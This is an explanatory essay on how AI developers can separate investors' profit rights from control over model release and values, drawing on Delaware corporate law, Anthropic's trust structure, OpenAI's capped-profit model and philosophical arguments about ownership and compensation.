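# Separating profit entitlements from governance rights over advanced AI

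## How a company's profits and decisions can be given to different people

Companies that develop advanced AI raise large sums from investors, who usually receive shares in return. An ordinary share gives its holder both a claim on the company's profits and a vote on who runs it, but company law also allows shares that carry only one of these rights. This matters for AI because the people who run a developer decide how a powerful technology reaches the public. Separating the rights raises the question of whether investors in an advanced AI system can receive everything their money earns and still have no say in how the company releases the system or what values the company builds into it.

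How a company can give its profits and its decisions to different people depends partly on what it owes its investors, and partly on whether the arrangement would survive once a great deal of money depended on it. Both questions involve corporate law, much of it Delaware's, because Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is incorporated there, as are many other large American companies.

### What a share contains

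Velasco's *The Fundamental Rights of the Shareholder* sorts shareholders' rights into four groups: economic, control, information and litigation rights. Economic rights include the right to sell one's shares and cash-flow rights, which entitle shareholders to part of the company's profits, of its sale price, or of what is left when it closes. Control rights let shareholders decide what the company does, directly or by choosing its directors. Information rights let them inspect certain records, and litigation rights let them sue directors who breach their duties.

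Most of these rights are weaker than they sound. Shareholders cannot demand a dividend, because the directors decide whether to pay one and may keep the profits in the business. According to figures Velasco cites, companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, paid out 34 percent of their reported profits in 2004. Investors in the index earned 10.9 percent that year, with 1.9 percentage points coming from dividends and the rest from rising share prices. For an investor in a fast-growing AI company, "full payment" is therefore likely to depend more on having a share that gains value and can be sold than on receiving dividends.

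Shareholders' voting power is also limited. They elect the directors, but they can generally vote on mergers and changes to the charter, the company's founding document, only when the directors propose them. Velasco still ranks the right to elect directors and the right to sell shares above all other shareholder rights. A nonvoting share carries a full claim on profits and can be sold, but its holder can't elect directors and can vote only where the law requires it.

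### From a shareholder's vote to an AI system's behaviour

Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, shareholders elect a company's directors each year, with one vote per share unless the charter provides otherwise. The directors, rather than the shareholders, manage the business or direct those who do, although the Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* also permits a charter to give the board's powers to someone else. According to *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's guide to its corporate law, the board sets long-term strategy and hires and fires the executives. Courts will generally not second-guess its business decisions, even unwise ones, if most directors had no conflicting interest and the board acted with care and in good faith.

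Executives in turn direct the staff who train, test and release AI systems. General corporate law has no special procedure for releasing a model or for writing the rules it should follow. Both are ordinary business decisions, which executives make under the board's authority. A shareholder majority that dislikes a release plan has to elect new directors, who then appoint a new chief executive to change the plan.

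In young companies, fewer steps separate investors from decisions. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes the usual bargain between a startup and its venture capital investors, the firms that buy stakes in risky new businesses. The investors receive preferred shares, which carry privileges that ordinary shares lack. They also insist on board seats, through which they can influence the choice of senior managers, the budget and a possible sale of the company. Fan and Nguyen treat OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as departures from this pattern.

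Lawyers and economists have argued about the link between owning a company and making its decisions since 1932, when Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means published *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*. They observed that ownership of large companies had spread over so many people that the typical shareholder could not oversee the managers, who were free to pursue ends other than profit (summarised in Demsetz, 1983, *The Structure of Ownership and the Theory of the Firm*). Berle and Means wrote that the corporation had split property into "nominal ownership and the power formerly joined to it".

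Demsetz doubted that owners had lost control. In a sample of fifty American firms between 1973 and 1982, directors and managers held 17.5 percent of the shares on average. In the ten largest manufacturers they held only 2.1 percent, but the twenty biggest shareholders together held about 18 percent. Demsetz argued that such large shareholders have reason to watch management, and that when management fails scattered owners, they can regroup through a takeover, a shareholder revolt or the purchase of a large stake.

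These figures show that large owners existed, but not how often they prevailed. More important for AI companies, all three of Demsetz's remedies depend on shares carrying votes. Someone who buys up scattered voting shares gains control of the company, but buying nonvoting shares only increases the buyer's claim on profits. Berle and Means described shareholders losing control as their numbers grew, which a determined buyer could reverse. A charter that withholds votes from investors deliberately denies them control and prevents them from gaining it by buying more of their shares.

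### Tools for splitting the bundle

The most direct way to separate profits from votes is to issue different classes of shares, with each class's votes and cash-flow rights set in the company's charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter V. Stock and Dividends*, a class may have full, limited or no voting power. Votes can therefore shift from one class's holders to another's without changing who receives the profits. The charter may also make a class's voting power depend on outside events, including a decision by any named person or body. For instance, founders could create shares that gain votes only if an independent panel finds that the company has broken a safety commitment. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists some shares that carry votes but no profits and others that carry profits but no votes.

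A trust separates the person who holds a share from the person or purpose it is held for. In a voting trust, shareholders transfer their shares to trustees, who cast the votes for the period set by a written agreement. The agreement can let the original owners keep the dividends. These trustees normally act for the investors who appointed them. A purpose trust serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries, so trustees who receive voting shares vote them to further that purpose, for example the safe development of AI. Purpose trusts are harder to enforce than ordinary trusts because they have no beneficiaries who can take a neglectful trustee to court, so the trust's founders or the law must give someone else the standing to do so.

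A nonprofit parent can similarly separate profits from control. The nonprofit holds the voting shares of a business, or some equivalent power to appoint its board, while investors hold claims on the business's profits. The nonprofit's board therefore chooses the business's directors instead of the investors, as happened at OpenAI. The nonprofit's board may answer to very few people. Under the Delaware Code (2024), a corporation without shares has members in place of shareholders, and it may give those members no votes. If no member can vote on dissolution, a majority of the governing body can dissolve the corporation under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter X. Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*.

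Contracts can divide control more finely. A company might promise an investor a board seat, or an outside body a veto over one kind of decision, and the contract transfers only the right it names. *When Should Control Be Shared?*, an article on joint ownership, argues that when several decisions are at stake, sharing ownership can bundle decision rights that would be better kept apart, and that negotiated vetoes can allocate them separately.

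Venture capital contracts routinely separate rights to profits from control. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) studied the contracts behind 213 investments in 119 companies, made by 14 venture capital firms between 1986 and 1999. The contracts allocated profits, board seats, votes and claims in a liquidation separately, and often made them depend on performance. If a company did badly, the investors obtained full control. If it did very well, they kept their cash-flow rights but gave up most of their control. The theoretical paper *Venture Capital Meets Contract Theory* similarly predicts that investors whose claims rise most steeply with success should hold fewer control rights, so that they do not interfere unduly with the entrepreneur.

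This is good evidence that sophisticated investors will accept profits without control, but weaker evidence that they will accept control by trustees. The people who gained control in these contracts were entrepreneurs, who usually owned a large part of the company and wanted it to prosper, and the investors could take control back if it did not. Investors would need different reasons to trust a trustee who has no stake in the profits and whose mandate may require giving some of them up.

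Converting a company to a public benefit corporation does not change who holds the votes. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* widens what directors may consider, but it gives the public no way to enforce that balance, and directors owe no duty to the people the purpose is meant to help. Only holders of at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, of shares worth $2 million if that is less, can sue over the balance. An informed director without a conflict of interest meets this duty to balance if some person of sound judgment would approve the decision. Investors who keep their votes can still elect directors who favour their returns.

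Directors of an ordinary Delaware company, whoever elected them, must seek the best lawful and ethical outcome for its stockholders. If they gave up profit purely for the public's sake, their legal position would be uncertain. The directors of a public benefit corporation could defend the same decision as part of their job. Changing who elects the board therefore solves a different problem from changing the board's duties, and a company that wants independent people to put safety ahead of returns has reason to do both.

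Outside regulation removes choices from the board without changing shareholders' rights. If a law forbids the release of a model before an official test, a public authority gains a veto over release, and the investors keep their votes and profits. According to the State of Delaware's guide, directors cannot cause a company to break the law in order to make a profit, so they may not treat a fine as a business expense. Regulation can also change how a company is governed internally. Fan and Nguyen propose a legal requirement that AI startups have a safety committee on the board, which would keep the decision with directors and make some of them answerable for safety. Delaware law also allows a company that needs a government licence to buy out shareholders whose presence would make it lose the licence, provided the shares were issued on those terms.

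### An invented company

Suppose a Delaware company has 101 shares. Investors hold 100 nonvoting shares, bought for $1 million each. An independent trustee holds the remaining share, which carries the only vote and no claim on profits. Economists call the gap between a holder's share of the votes and its share of the cash-flow rights a wedge. The trustee's wedge is 100 percentage points, the largest possible.

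In its third year the company earns $50 million. The directors declare a dividend of $20 million and spend the other $30 million on computing power. Each nonvoting share receives $200,000, and the trustee receives nothing. The investors might have preferred to receive the whole $50 million, but they cannot vote the directors out, because the trustee casts the only vote at the annual election and fills every seat on the board.

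A larger firm then offers to acquire the company through a merger for $500 million. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IX. Merger, Consolidation or Conversion*, the board must approve the agreement, and then a majority of the stock entitled to vote must adopt it. Only the trustee's one share carries a vote, though the investors receive notice at least 20 days before the meeting. If the trustee agrees, each investor receives $5 million, five times the original investment. If the trustee refuses, for example because the buyer has a poor safety record, the merger fails and the investors keep their shares. They can still sell them individually, but a buyer who acquired all 100 would be entitled to all future profits without being able to choose a director.

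The investors keep some protection. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter VIII. Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, even a nonvoting class votes on a charter amendment that would harm its special rights. The trustee and the board could not amend the charter to halve the dividends due on the investors' shares without the investors' approval. However, Velasco points out that directors can avoid this class vote by putting the amendment in a merger agreement, because only stock entitled to vote is counted in a merger vote. Careful investors will therefore ask for a class vote on mergers as well.

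If the company were also a public benefit corporation, the investors could jointly sue over how the directors balanced competing interests. The trustee, with one share in 101, would fall short of the 2 percent holding needed to sue and would have to rely on replacing the directors.

### Three decisions

"Control" of an AI company covers several different decisions, and it is worth keeping three of them apart.

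One governance decision is when to release a model, to whom and with what safeguards. This is a yes-or-no decision made on a particular date, so it suits a veto, which a contract or a regulator can provide. Another is what values the model follows, including what it refuses to do and whose instructions prevail when two people want different things. Staff settle much of this through many small choices during training. A board or an outside body can approve a written set of principles, but a single vote is a poor way to check how faithfully the training carries them out.

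The remaining decision, whether to sell or restructure the company, is the only one in which the law gives voting shareholders a direct say. A merger, a sale of substantially all the assets or a dissolution generally needs their approval as well as the board's. Voting shareholders influence decisions about release and values only by electing directors. An investor who accepts nonvoting shares therefore gives up a direct say in the company's sale and an indirect say in what its models do.

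The power to sell or restructure a company can undo any agreement about who gets its profits and who makes its decisions. A buyer can install a new board with different views on safety, and an amended charter can return votes to investors. Founders can make this harder by writing a charter that requires a larger majority for such changes. Under the Delaware Code, only that same larger majority can later remove the requirement, so the protection depends on the resolve of the people whose votes make up that majority.

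## The view that paying investors settles what they are owed

Delaware law lets a company sell a share of its profits without selling a vote, but a legal arrangement can still be unfair. Defenders of this arrangement need a moral argument that investors who receive the return they paid for have no further complaint when others decide how an AI company uses its technology. The best version of that argument begins with the purposes of ownership. People want income from a thing and control over it for different reasons, so someone may have a good claim to the income and no claim to control.

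### Why income and control may need separate reasons

In 1961 the legal scholar A. M. Honoré listed eleven standard elements of ownership, including a right to manage a thing, which means deciding who may use it and how, and a separate right to the income from it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property*, a person may hold either right without the other. Trusts have long separated the two. Grey (1980), in *The Disintegration of Property*, describes a landowner who may leave a field idle although developing it would pay well, and who then hands the land to a trustee to manage for someone else's benefit. An AI company's trustees would need the freedom the landowner had before handing over the land, because withholding a profitable model is like leaving the field idle.

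The philosopher John Christman argued that this division matters morally in a 1994 article, "Distributive Justice and the Complex Structure of Ownership". In his account, control rights let an owner use, possess, manage, modify, consume or part with a thing. Income rights, which roughly match a shareholder's cash-flow rights, let the owner gain from trading it. Owners can exercise most control rights alone, but they earn income only if others agree to trade.

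Christman also thinks that the two groups protect different interests. Control protects autonomy, which Christman defines as having preferences that are authentically one's own, and people cannot develop such preferences without some control over their surroundings. Income rights serve the interests that individuals and society have in how wealth is distributed, so society may decide how far those rights extend. As Weithman (1995) explains in a review of the article, a tax on income therefore helps to define the owner's right rather than invading a right the owner already had.

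Christman's reasoning weakens claims to income but leaves claims to control fairly strong. A government that followed it would tax an AI company's profits heavily and leave its owners in charge, which is nearly the reverse of paying investors in full and giving control to somebody else. The reasoning therefore gives only limited support to separation. If control and income need different justifications, a good claim to one does not prove a claim to the other, but this does not justify transferring control to the public.

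Autonomy is also a poor reason for giving control to most investors. People who cannot decide what happens in their own homes lose something important, but a pension fund with 2 percent of an AI developer has no authentic preferences to develop, and its members may never learn how it voted. Founders who have spent years building a company have a better case. Norman (2015) complains in *Rawls on Markets and Corporate Governance* that egalitarian philosophers have said very little about who should own and govern large firms, so applying Christman's reasoning to companies takes some guesswork.

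Weithman accepts that control and income differ but doubts that Christman has drawn the line clearly. Running a business on one's own land looks like a control right, because the owner is using the land as he or she likes. Yet the business also earns income and cannot last without other people's cooperation. Similarly, a company that releases an AI model is using its asset and earning from it in a single act.

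Weithman's other criticism is that control serves more than autonomy. People usually have to look after what they control, and caring for a pet, a rosebush or a field teaches them responsibility. Society also gains when careful people control its farmland, houses and works of art. Weithman concludes that a law against destroying a great painting, or against carelessly dumping dangerous chemicals on one's land, defines what control the owner has, just as a tax defines what income the owner has. Christman's argument lacks this step, which lets the public interest set the limits of control as well. By the same reasoning, a government that forbade a dangerous AI release would not be taking anything that belonged to the company's owners.

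The point about care can also favour owners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) reports Aristotle's view that people make more progress when each attends to his own business. If he was right, trustees with no share in the profits would need some other reason to look after a company well.

### Sharing profits without sharing decisions

AI companies often speak of "democratising" AI. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) separates four meanings of the phrase. Democratising use makes AI tools easier to obtain. Democratising development helps more people build them. Democratising profits spreads the wealth AI companies earn, for example through taxes or donations. Democratising governance gives a wider group, including the people AI affects, influence over how companies use, develop and share it.

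A company can share its profits without giving up any control over its decisions. If an AI developer paid an equal dividend to every household in the world, its executives could still release a model that most of those households opposed, and the dividend would give nobody a way to object. Conversely, a public assembly could decide on releases while investors kept all the profits. Seger and colleagues describe a similar split between using a system and benefiting from it. An AI tool that discovers drugs could also discover poisons, so a society might allow only a few people to run it while making the resulting medicines available to everyone who needs them.

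Seger and colleagues put the governance of AI ahead of spreading its use, development or profits. They argue that spreading any of these three can do good or harm, and that whether it is desirable depends on the interests and values of the people affected. They also worry that individual companies have unchecked control over a technology that could transform society, and that competition pushes those companies towards reckless decisions. They compare this with the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, which they attribute largely to cost-cutting by BP. The spill shows how much harm a company under commercial pressure can do, but not that other decision-makers would have chosen better.

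### The argument in steps

Put together, these ideas yield an argument for paying investors and placing control elsewhere:

1. The right to a company's profits and the right to direct it are separable, so a good claim to the profits does not establish a claim to direct the company.
2. Supplying money entitles investors to what the company promised them in exchange, and to nothing more.
3. A company can promise investors a return alone, and can pay it in full while other people hold control.
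4. Decisions about an advanced AI system's release and values give those who make them power over many people who never agreed to the investment.
5. Power over people who never agreed to the investment needs its own justification, and having supplied the money is not one.
6. Investors who have received their promised return therefore have no further claim to control, which should go to whoever can justify holding it.

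Some philosophers would dispute premise 1, that the rights are separable. They regard property as a single relation between a person and a thing, and some fear that treating it as a bundle of separate rights hides its importance to a free society. They may be right about umbrellas and houses, but company charters already separate rights to profits from voting rights. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, for example, describes trustees who hold a special class of stock under arrangements meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company.

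If investors should receive what the company promised and nothing more (premise 2), someone who bought nonvoting shares cannot later demand a vote. Nor can a company that sold voting shares take the votes back, because those investors paid for votes and profits together. The argument therefore covers people who bought shares without votes or who agree to give their votes up. It applies to other voting shareholders only if their votes matter only because they protect returns, in which case money might replace the votes.

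How much power an AI company has over outsiders (premise 4) is a question of fact. A subscriber to a chatbot has agreed to some terms, but a worker who loses a job to the same model has not, nor has the victim of a fraud committed with it. The premise is weak for a program that sorts holiday photographs and much stronger for a system that could help attack a power grid. It is also weaker where the law already settles the important decisions, since the company then has less power to justify.

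The demand for a separate justification (premise 5) also applies to ordinary businesses, which may be able to meet it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jennifer owns a steel factory. She may close it in her own interest even if the closure ruins the local community, and she can call the police to evict employees who occupy the building. Few people conclude that Jennifer must give up her factory, but her power still needs defending, because private property lets owners disregard other people's needs and backs those owners with public force at public expense. A defence might be that factories generally run better under private owners, that safety laws restrain those owners, and that workers can look for other jobs.

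Investors in an AI company could offer the same kind of defence by arguing that companies under investor control build better systems and that regulation can deal with the dangers. Under the premise, investors need a reason to govern besides having paid, and this defence could supply one. Trustees, founders and government ministers would need a reason too, because they would also hold power over people who never agreed to the investment. The argument can defeat an investor's automatic claim to govern, but choosing a replacement means comparing the candidates.

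### When control changes the profits

The hardest objection is to premise 3, the claim that a company can pay investors in full while others hold control. Whoever decides when to release a model also affects how much profit there is to share. If trustees delay a product for a year, even an investor entitled to all the profit receives less, though the investor's percentage stays the same.

A version of this problem exists in ordinary companies, where managers do not always do what is best for shareholders. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, divide the resulting cost into three parts: what shareholders spend on watching managers, what managers spend on reassuring shareholders, and the loss that remains despite both. In their account, investors still buy shares, but those who expect managers to fall short offer less for them, so much of the cost falls on the seller.

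The same reasoning applies to trustees who put safety ahead of profit. Suppose investors expect a share to be worth 110 in a year under profit-seeking control, and they want a 10 percent return for the risk of holding it. They will pay 100 for it today. Now suppose independent trustees run the company, and everyone expects them to forgo a tenth of its value by delaying some products and refusing some customers. The share should then be worth 99 in a year, and investors will pay 90 today. A buyer who pays 90 and ends the year with 99 has earned 10 percent, the same return as under profit-seeking control, so the trustees' caution has not cost this buyer anything.

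By contrast, an owner who paid 100 before the company announced the change now holds a share worth 90 and has lost 10. The loss is the same whatever the owner originally paid, so someone who paid only 40 for a share years ago is also 10 poorer than on the day before the announcement. The company also loses when it next raises money, because it must sell ten new shares at 90 to raise the 900 that nine would have raised at 100. The existing owners, including the founders, end up with a smaller part of the business.

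The company cannot make up this loss from its own funds. If it pays each owner 10 in cash, each share falls from 90 to 80, so the owner still has 90 in all. Compensation has to come from someone other than the shareholders, perhaps a donor or a government acting for the people who benefit from the added caution. Founders could also bear the cost by giving up some of their own shares.

The tenth is an invented figure, and nobody knows the true one. Trustees might even raise a company's value, if their caution prevented a disaster or won over nervous customers. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation "could cause some investors to discount the stock", but gave no amount.

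Trustees also will not behave exactly as investors expect. Suppose there is a three-in-four chance that they forgo nothing and a one-in-four chance that they block the company's main product, cutting the share's value from 100 to 60. Buyers who care only about the average outcome will again pay 90. If the trustees block the product, those buyers lose 30 each, but this is bad luck rather than injustice, provided the company described the trustees' powers honestly. If the trustees had secretly decided on the block before the sale, the price of 90 would have rested on false information and the buyers would have a fair complaint.

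Robert Goodin's theory of compensation helps explain why the two groups of investors have different claims. In a chapter of *Compensatory Justice* (Chapman, ed., 1991), the political theorist argues that compensation should give people the "full and perfect equivalent" of what they lost, so that they can continue with plans they reasonably based on the existing state of affairs. Goodin does not think every disappointed hope deserves payment. Governments guarantee bank deposits but not the value of stock portfolios, because nobody can reasonably count on high business profits. Thieves and monopolists also have no claim to keep their gains. An owner whose share was worth 100 only because the market expected the company to break safety laws could hardly demand 10 in compensation when trustees decided to obey those laws.

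Goodin also suggests that governments can avoid upsetting people's plans by announcing changes long in advance. This works less well for shares than for jobs or pensions, because a share's price reflects what buyers expect to happen later. An announcement that trustees will take over in ten years would lower the price at once, though by less than an immediate takeover would. Notice therefore fully protects only investors who buy their shares after it is given.

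Existing voters may also have a right to refuse the deal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a distinction that the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed drew in 1972. Under a property rule, nobody can take what you own unless you agree, and you name the price. Under a liability rule, someone can take it without your agreement by paying a sum that the state sets. A property rule usually protects a house against a neighbour, but only a liability rule protects it against a government that wants to build a road. If a property rule protects an investor's votes, a payment of 10 doesn't settle what the investor is owed until the investor accepts it. Under a liability rule, a government could take those votes by law and settle the matter by paying their assessed value.

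"Fully compensated" can therefore mean two things. New investors are fully compensated if the price they pay reflects, based on honest information, how the people in control are likely to act, so that they can expect the usual return for the risk. Existing investors are fully compensated if they are as well off as they were before the change, which in the example requires 10 from somebody else, and if they have agreed to any loss of votes that legally requires their consent. Investors are not guaranteed the highest profit the company could have made under either definition. No company owes its shareholders that much, and trustees who had to guarantee it could never turn down a profitable release.

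### People who want control for its own sake

In the example, control is a means to money, but some people want it for other reasons. Goshen and Hamdani (2016), in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, argue that founders want control chiefly to carry out a plan they believe in more strongly than their investors do. Investors want it to protect themselves against bad management. Henry Ford's first car company, which investors controlled, closed after Ford insisted on perfecting the design before selling anything. Investors in his second company replaced him with Henry Leland. Ford kept control of the third, the Ford Motor Company, and it became one of the most successful businesses in history.

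The story fits the theory, although Leland also did well with the car Ford had designed for the second company. It still shows why a founder and an investor can disagree about a fair price for control. If a founder believes a plan will make each share worth 150 and investors expect 100, a payment based on the market price will seem 50 too low to the founder, and nobody can check who is right without letting the founder try the plan.

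People may also value control apart from any plan for using it. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, tested this in a laboratory game with real payments. One player, the principal, could keep a decision or hand it to another, the agent. Whoever held the decision chose between two projects and paid for a level of effort, which set the project's chance of success. Each principal named the lowest agent effort at which they would hand over the decision, so at that level, keeping it and handing it over should have been equally attractive to them.

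The researchers later presented the two outcomes to the same principals as plain lotteries, without mentioning who had made the decision, and measured how much each lottery was worth to them. On average, the principals valued the lottery that came from handing over the decision 16.7 percent more, so they had in effect been willing to give up that much to stay in charge. The amount rose with the sums at stake, which suggests that it would not vanish outside the laboratory, although a founder's feelings about a company differ greatly from a player's feelings about a game. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020), which reports later experiments in France and Japan, traced the preference to a wish for self-reliance and found no significant role for a desire for power.

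These results suggest that money can compensate many people for losing control, but that it takes more than the market price. The principals did have a threshold at which they would give up control. But a buyer pays only for the benefits they expect from control, which don't include the seller's satisfaction in being in charge. A founder who receives the market value of a controlling stake may therefore be worse off, while an index fund probably is not, because it has no self-reliance to lose.

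Some losses may have no right price. Radin (1993), in *Compensation and Commensurability*, points out that if money and a harm have no common measure, payment cannot return a person to their earlier position. *The Irreplaceability of Place* applies a related idea of Goodin's to people who lose their homeland. Compensation can give people another means to the same end or help them pursue a different end, and the article argues that neither is adequate when what they lost is irreplaceable. A founder who started an AI company to make the technology safe might say something similar about losing control of the company, since money would pay for other projects but not for that one.

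Even so, an attachment to power over other people does not justify keeping it. Bartling and colleagues quote an extreme case from Adam Smith's lectures of the 1760s. Smith predicted that slave owners who governed themselves would never free their slaves, because they loved domination too much, but that love gave them no right to keep ruling anyone. A founder's attachment to an AI company is far more innocent and may be a good reason to pay the founder generously, but people outside the company who bear the risks of its decisions can still ask why the founder should be the one making those decisions.

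Investors who wanted votes for the sake of safety may lose very little, even without payment, if trustees who share their aims take over. But a higher return will not give these investors what they wanted if the trustees turn out to be reckless.

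## The view that investors' returns should be capped or shared

If a company owes its investors only the return it promised them, it can promise them less than all of its profits. Supporters of a capped return want an AI company to limit in advance how much each investor can receive, usually to a multiple of their investment, and to give anything above that to a public cause. Others would leave returns uncapped and give away part of the profits or some of the shares. Both groups think a company that succeeds with advanced AI could earn far more than it needed to offer investors, while people who never invested lose their jobs or face other risks.

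Caps and gifts change who receives the money, but not who decides when to release a model or what values it follows. A company could cap every investor's return at three times the amount invested and still let those investors elect the whole board.

### OpenAI's limit of 100 times

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In March 2019 it set up OpenAI LP, a partnership it called a "capped-profit" company, to raise money from investors. OpenAI (2019) said that it needed billions of dollars for computing power and skilled staff, and that no existing legal structure let it raise that much while still serving its mission. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people across a wide range of tasks, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI expected success to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors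 and staff, and it wanted most of that value to benefit everyone.

The cap worked as follows:

1. Before investing, each investor negotiated a cap with the partnership. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in. Employees held similar claims, which also had caps.
2. The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership, and only directors with no financial stake in it could vote on payouts to investors and employees.
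3. Investors and employees received their shares of each payout until their totals reached their caps.
4. Everything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

Suppose a first-round investor put in $10 million, which made the cap $1 billion. If the investor's share of all payouts came to $300 million, the investor kept all of it. If it came to $4 billion, the investor kept $1 billion and the nonprofit received the other $3 billion.

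The announcement gave no further detail about the order of payment. The legal scholar Gad Weiss reports in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that by 2024 the nonprofit shared the profits with investors and employees, so it could apparently receive some money before anyone reached a cap.

The cap did not guarantee investors any return. Every investor signed an agreement that the partnership's duty to OpenAI's charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI also said that, to avoid a dangerous race, it might merge with another developer that shared its values, even if investors then received nothing. Investors therefore had to allow for the chance that OpenAI would succeed and still pay them less than the cap.

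OpenAI called the first multiple "commensurate with the risks in front of us" and expected to offer lower ones as it made progress. Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps and that Microsoft, which became OpenAI's main commercial partner that summer, was not part of the first round. Weiss cites a rumour that returns on Microsoft's first $1 billion were capped at 20 times the investment. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI negotiated each later cap with the investor, and in 2021 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the cap was in "single digits". OpenAI moved all its investors to ordinary stock in 2025, so there is no practical example of an investor reaching a cap.

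### When a capped return is still full payment

New investors are fully compensated if they can expect the usual return for the risk they take. If that return is 10 percent a year, compounded over ten years, they need to receive 2.59 times their money on average, counting the investments that fail.

Now suppose an AI company has a 90 percent chance of returning nothing, a 9 percent chance of returning 10 times the stake and a 1 percent chance of returning 1,000 times the stake. The average return is 10.9 times the stake, with 0.9 from the middle outcome (9 percent of 10) and 10 from the top outcome (1 percent of 1,000). A cap of 100 times the stake doesn't affect the middle outcome but cuts the top outcome's contribution from 10 to 1. The average falls to 1.9 times the stake, or about 6.6 percent a year over ten years, which underpays the investors.

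A small change in the odds reverses the answer. If the top outcome has a 2 percent chance and the chance of getting nothing back falls to 89 percent, the average return under the cap rises to 2.9 times the investment, or about 11.2 percent a year.

| Chance of nothing | Chance of 10 times | Chance of 1,000 times | Average without a cap | Average with a 100-times cap | Enough to reach 2.59? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
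| 90% | 9% | 1% | 10.9 | 1.9 | No |
| 89% | 9% | 2% | 20.9 | 2.9 | Yes |

Whether a 100-times cap was fair depends on whether the chance of enormous success was above or below about 1.7 percent. Nobody in 2019 could have told a 1 percent chance from a 2 percent chance, so nobody could have proved the cap fair or unfair. The best available test is whether informed investors accepted it, and some did. However, the first round included a charitable foundation, and OpenAI described its investors as "mission-aligned", so some of them may have been willing to take less than the usual return.

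A company facing the longer odds could raise the cap to about 170 times the stake, which would bring the average return to 2.59 times. Or it could keep the cap at 100 times and cut its share price by 44 percent. Each dollar would then buy almost 1.8 times as many shares, so the middle outcome would pay 17.7 times the stake instead of 10. The top outcome would still pay 100 times, but the average would again reach 2.59. The founders would have to give up more of the company to sell shares at the lower price.

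Lower caps can be fair to later investors, who take less risk. If an investment pays either its full cap or nothing after ten years, investors need a 2.6 percent chance of success under a cap of 100 times their investment to expect a return of 10 percent a year. They need a 13 percent chance under a cap of 20 times, and a 29 percent chance under a cap of nine times. An established company with paying customers might well offer a 29 percent chance, but a research laboratory with no product probably cannot.

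The timing of a cap on investors' returns from an AI company matters. Investors who back a hundred such companies lose everything on about 90 of them and rely on the rare winner to make up for it. Once a company has succeeded, a return of 1,000 times looks like far more than anybody needed to be offered. If a government or a board imposed a cap at that point, it would take away investors' compensation for losses that nobody had offered to share.

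### How a cap changes what investors want

OpenAI later gave another reason for the cap. A page on its structure, which Weiss quotes, described it as a way to encourage investors and employees to balance commercial aims with safety instead of pursuing only profit. The idea is that people who have little more to gain have less reason to press for a hasty release. If this worked, a cap could influence decisions without changing anyone's voting rights. Weiss doubts that it works, for two reasons.

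Many investors in AI companies profit in ways that a cap on returns from their shares would not limit. Large technology companies often invest to gain early access to a startup's technology and staff, or to create demand for their own products. Deals that involved corporate investors accounted for 89.7 percent of the capital invested in generative AI startups in 2023. Weiss also cites a survey of 79 corporate venture funds in which only 11 percent put financial aims ahead of strategic ones. A company that sells computing power to an AI developer earns more as the developer trains and runs larger models, whatever limit applies to the company's shares in the developer.

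A cap also does not limit the income that individuals get from stakes in other companies that do business with the AI developer, even if every deal is on fair terms. Weiss mentions press reports that OpenAI did business, or discussed doing business, with companies in which Altman had a stake, including the fusion energy startup Helion.

Some investors can profit in other ways, such as by selling to the company. This is a strong objection to the claim that caps make investors care about safety, but it does not show that caps underpay them. If anything, these investors can accept a lower cap and still do well. To limit their total profit, the company would have to count their sales to it towards the cap, which would be hard because the investors incur costs in making those sales.

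The other objection is that a cap can make investors afraid of risk, including risks worth taking for safety. Weiss imagines a startup worth $100 million with two shareholders who own half each, one capped and one not. Its managers want to add a safety feature that would benefit society. The feature has an even chance of raising the company's value to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits for example, or lowering it to $90 million, because it costs more than it saves. On average the company gains $5 million, so the uncapped shareholder gains $2.5 million and supports it. The capped shareholder's view depends on the cap:

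| Cap on the shareholder's payout | Payout if the company falls to $90 million | Payout if it rises to $120 million | Average payout | Change caused by the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | None |
| $50 million | $45 million | $50 million | $47.5 million | Loses $2.5 million |
| $500 million | $45 million | $60 million | $52.5 million | Gains $2.5 million |

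Suppose a company is considering a feature that would help both the company and the public. A shareholder whose returns are capped at $50 million already expects to receive the maximum. The feature can only reduce that payout, so the shareholder opposes it on financial grounds. With a $500 million cap, the shareholder behaves as if there were no cap. With a $5 million cap, the shareholder has no financial interest either way, so even mild concern for the public would be enough to win their support.

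Weiss is right about the safety feature, but a capped shareholder would be cautious about reckless plans too. Suppose the managers want to rush out a product that has an even chance of raising the company's value to $160 million or lowering it to $60 million. The uncapped shareholder gains $5 million on average and approves. The shareholder with the $50 million cap receives either $50 million or $30 million, loses $10 million on average and objects. A cap near the expected payout therefore discourages gambles in general. This helps the public if the company's riskier choices are mostly hurried releases rather than safety measures, which seems more likely for a company in a commercial race.

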